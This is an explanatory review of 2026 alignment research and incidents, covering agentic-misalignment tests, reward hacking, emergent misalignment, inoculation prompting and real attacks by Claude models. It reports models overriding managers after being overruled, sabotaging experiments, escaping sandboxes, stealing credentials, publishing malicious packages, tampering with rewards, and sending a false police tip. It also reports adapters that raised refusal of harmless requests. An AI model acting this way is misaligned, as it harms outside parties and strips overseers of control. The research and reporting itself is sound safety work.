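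### New scenarios for later models

A score of zero on the original tests has also become less informative. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small rerun of the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios, none of the four models committed the harmful act, including two from OpenAI and xAI. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never blackmailed anyone in a modified version of the test, with or without further training. If models without Anthropic's training also pass, passing is weak evidence that the training is responsible. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the scenarios. This was not possible for the models in Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments, because their pretraining ended before the scenarios became public.

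In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new settings. In one, an AI agent at a fictional research project has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for introspection. The agent's manager has overruled it, and the experiment is about to run. The researchers tested each model 20 times.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. None of the five Claude models did, but they often stopped or altered it without permission and then told the team:

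| Model | Unauthorised but disclosed interventions, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

All five models are later than Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic had trained them with the newer methods. They were open about what they did, which makes it different from sabotage or blackmail, but they still overrode the people in charge. The blackmail test wouldn't detect this. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by searching for failures in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank models fairly or to estimate how often this happens in real use.

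### How much outside support there is

Almost all the evidence for Anthropic's methods comes from Anthropic, which designed the training, the tests and much of the grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that evaluators from the same family as the model they assess may share its assumptions. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models and acknowledge that other developers might get different results. They can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. The honeypot suite did not include the 2026 security incidents involving Claude models.

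The closest thing to a replication is *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), which adapted the method to four small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, a mixture of difficult advice and stories about AI characters. It also wrote a control set of the same size, based on a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each set and attached it to a model without changing the model's own parameters.

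The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B as an email agent in scenarios where leaking information would serve its goal or prevent its replacement. The constitution adapter almost eliminated leaking, as did an adapter made by subtracting the control adapter's effect from the constitution adapter's. They trained the adapters on the pretrained model and then transferred them to the finished assistant, so the effect did not depend on including the documents in Anthropic's post-training.

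The control set, which lacked the ethical content, makes it easier to separate the effect of content from the effects of volume and variety. Each set had 45 million tokens, with similar lengths and similar measures of diversity, and they differed mainly in the document they were based on. The constitution adapters strengthened the model's defences against attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, while the control adapters mostly weakened them.

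However, the combined adapters raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered its scores on coding and tool use. The effects in the other three model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent. The replication is only partly independent, because Lowet was also an Anthropic fellow and the experiment used Claude models to write the data and grade the agents' behaviour.

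*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) provides related evidence from a model trained only to be helpful. Fine-tuning on examples that followed a constitution made the model safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the examples. The model generalised from some kinds of harmful request to others, which is a smaller step than generalising from giving advice to acting as an agent.

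Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Their experiments tested what happens when safety data leave a gap, and the examples they added always showed the behaviour Anthropic wanted.

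## When training rewards the wrong behaviour

Developers can choose the examples in supervised fine-tuning, but in RL they choose only the tasks and the scoring. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts names, and the model gets full marks if the program passes ten tests. A model that writes out the ten expected answers gets full marks without sorting anything, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

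### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

In CoinRun, every reward was correct, but going right always led to the coin in the training levels. In the sorting environment, the intended goal (sorting names) and the proxy (passing ten tests) require different programs, but training rewards the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee assumes correct rewards, so it doesn't apply here.

More varied data is unlikely to help if the added examples reward the same wrong behaviour. A thousand programming problems whose tests all accept hard-coded answers would teach the model to hard-code answers to a thousand kinds of problem. Variety would help if hard-coding failed in most of the new environments, but the improvement would come from the correct rewards, which the variety would only spread over more situations.

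A model rewarded for writing out the answers to programming tests might have learned to do this only on such tests, to get a high score by any means, or to disregard what users want. All three fit the training data. A faulty reward can therefore start a habit, but how far the habit spreads to settings unlike the training depends on how the model generalises.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a small case from February 2026. During RL, Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also added too many caveats to its answers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

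### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The models' answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that humans should be enslaved. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues later produced it using bad medical and financial advice.

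*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but framed as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. What the code implied about the assistant that wrote it also seems to have mattered.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers had no such effect. A reasoning model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when the researchers used RL to reward it for incorrect information or insecure code. The effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse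 harmful requests.

The researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers than on right ones. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the model trained on insecure code, but more remained in one trained on bad legal information.

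On this account, the model learned during pretraining how different kinds of people talk, and fine-tuning on wrong answers made it act more like the bad ones. The fine-tuning data doesn't have to contain the bad behaviour that appears in new settings, because the model already learned it in pretraining.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. The content of a few examples therefore mattered far more than the volume of earlier training. But the score came from open-ended questions, so the model could still behave badly in other settings.

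### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Betley and colleagues put bad examples in the training data. In an ordinary RL run, the model would have to discover the bad behaviour itself. To study this case, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 of its own RL environments. Models had hacked some of these in real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be hacked.

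The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios in which another language model supplied the results of its actions. In tests of hacking skill, it broke out of its simulated enclosure, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before the reward-hacking training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

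The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no misaligned way to earn a higher reward. The researchers found no signs that it sought to preserve itself, sabotage research, or gain reward beyond the task it was working on. Its misalignment was narrower than that of the villainous character OpenAI described, but it did severe harm in pursuit of a score.

It also explains why ordinary audits looked normal. A reward seeker has no reason to misbehave when auditors ask about its values or present a moral dilemma with no sign of a grader. This is like testing the CoinRun agent only on levels where the coin is at the end. One of the researchers said it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that this model was misaligned.

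Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later used a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The model trained to reward hack attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs. Anthropic also tested eight of its production models, and none attacked it.

The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to serious harm in new settings, but it doesn't show how much hacking this takes. The researchers chose all 80 environments for their faults. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mixture in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over 10% of environments, and some of those were merely broken or misconfigured. The researchers also didn't report varying the number of environments, so it is unclear whether the variety of hacks made the behaviour spread further.

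### RL with little wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov got a milder result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied, exploitable programming environments without telling the models beforehand that exploits existed. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so.

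The habit carried over to some new environments, including a chess test where a model can cheat to beat a strong program. It carried over less well to tasks outside programming. In unfamiliar environments, the models often stopped after the first trick they tried, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy one. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximise reward.

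They found almost no misalignment beyond this. Scores were close to zero on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretended alignment, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil and forbidden. The hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the model's behaviour on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

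Anthropic researchers had used the same tests in 2025 and found strong misalignment in a model that learned to hack real coding environments, but they had first told the model about the hacks in synthetic documents or prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. The choice of model is less likely to explain the difference, because their two models both became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. The UK AI Security Institute also taught GPT-OSS about the hacks before training it on hackable problems, and found some misalignment, but not consistently.

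Varied training environments might even have limited the spread of the bad behaviour. A model that learns one trick that always works may come to treat cheating as part of its character, which may not happen if it has to learn many different tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this explanation but admit that it is partly hindsight, and they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. They also can't rule out that their RL was too short or badly tuned.

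In both Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment and Anthropic's 80-environment one, models pursued reward where it was easy to see and otherwise behaved normally. Most of the tests on which Yudelson and Ivanov found no misalignment have no obvious reward, and Anthropic's model also looked aligned on such tests, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. They differ mainly on how far a model will go to win a score. Yudelson and Ivanov don't report a test in which getting the score required attacking another organisation, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

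### Documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable

If the damage comes from what reward hacking implies about the model, a developer could try to change that implication. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer counts as disobedience. The educational framing in Betley and colleagues' control experiment seems to have worked similarly.

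Developers can't always control the prompts used in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could provide the same protection. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then trained the model with RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to get a high score.

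The documents made the model describe reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, defend this view in debates, and approve more of its own hacking. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment score from ten measures, including willingness to frame a colleague for misconduct, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

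The documents also made models start hacking sooner, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. By the end of training, hacking models in both groups cheated nearly 100% of the time, and misalignment stopped rising once they reached that rate. Some of the misalignment was already present before RL, on a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, but leaving that test out did not change the overall pattern.

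Jose and Stastny then tried to create a link that the model didn't already have, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers preferred this way of judging. After RL, the model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone. The documents in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment had a similar effect.

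The researchers conclude that training on documents can add a new association but does not easily override an old one. The model presumably learned to link cheating with bad character during pretraining, from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the documents. More documents, or better ones, might override that link. The experiment used one model and one RL environment, and trained only a small add-on to the model. The researchers also acknowledge that adding an association is hard to distinguish from overriding one, because their first set of documents also added a link, between hacking and helpfulness.

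Even so, the result suggests that developers may be misled if they test such training by asking the model about its beliefs. The model's answers suggested that the documents had worked, and only later training revealed that they had not. Answers to such questions also suggested that the documents had worked for the charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

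In four incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems while their developer's evaluators were using them. Nobody was trying to create a misaligned model. Each incident happened during an outside company's cybersecurity test, in which the model was asked to break into a fictional target and told it had no internet access. The company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

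Anthropic names two problems in the models' behaviour. One is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to carry on. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

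The model could therefore recognise a real system but did not use that ability. When the researchers added more signs in replays that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that they might be, but its actions hardly changed. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

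Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Recent Claude models almost never misbehaved on the blackmail honeypot, but that result did not show how they would behave in such an exercise. Anthropic has since built simulations with these features. The table shows how often some of its models took a severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise, and how often they tried to break out of their sandbox during ordinary software tasks.

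| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all these simulations, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 attempted escape more often. The rates also aren't estimates for real use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and a model could correctly conclude that it was in a simulation.

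### Possible causes in training

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models were more willing than others to break out. It bases this partly on the fact that the model trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face site. The training records are less clear. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that the tests won't check a forbidden shortcut, appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of RL episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged them directly.

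A more specific possible cause is a feature that hardly varied in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by noting, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. Some of these tasks could not be solved because the environment was faulty. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Shah and colleagues warned about this kind of fixed feature, and adding more simulated tasks would not remove it.

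Anthropic also regrets leaving out a few environments it had built, in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the environments made models lazy, so Anthropic released the version without them.

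It now considers this a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. They rated biased reasoning in new simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The midway copy averaged 5.2 before this extra training and 2.8 after it, while the released model averaged 4.1.

Anthropic attributes the improvement to the diversity of the added environments, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of volume or coverage. It does show that correctly rewarded examples can reduce a problem that ordinary RL left in place. In the 2025 experiment on reward hacking, more diverse safety training that rewarded the right behaviour also reduced misalignment, according to Yudelson and Ivanov.

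### Repairing the environments

Much of Anthropic's work has therefore gone into the rewards themselves. By the spring of 2026, its teams were producing new RL environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April, before the worst of the incidents, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and allowed flagged environments back only after they were repaired. Anthropic says some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It has since been tightening the rules for dismissing warnings and continues to add alignment environments, including deliberately impossible versions of ordinary tasks.

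Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show less biased reasoning than earlier models, and Anthropic thinks these changes may be the reason. But the models also differ from earlier ones in other ways, and Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pointed to its RL environments as a source of its problems.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside cybersecurity. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. In another, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which was marked as spam. Anthropic links the cases it disclosed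 to a tendency to try to work around a broken tool or an impossible task instead of stopping to report the problem. It is still reviewing its training environments for rewards that encourage this.
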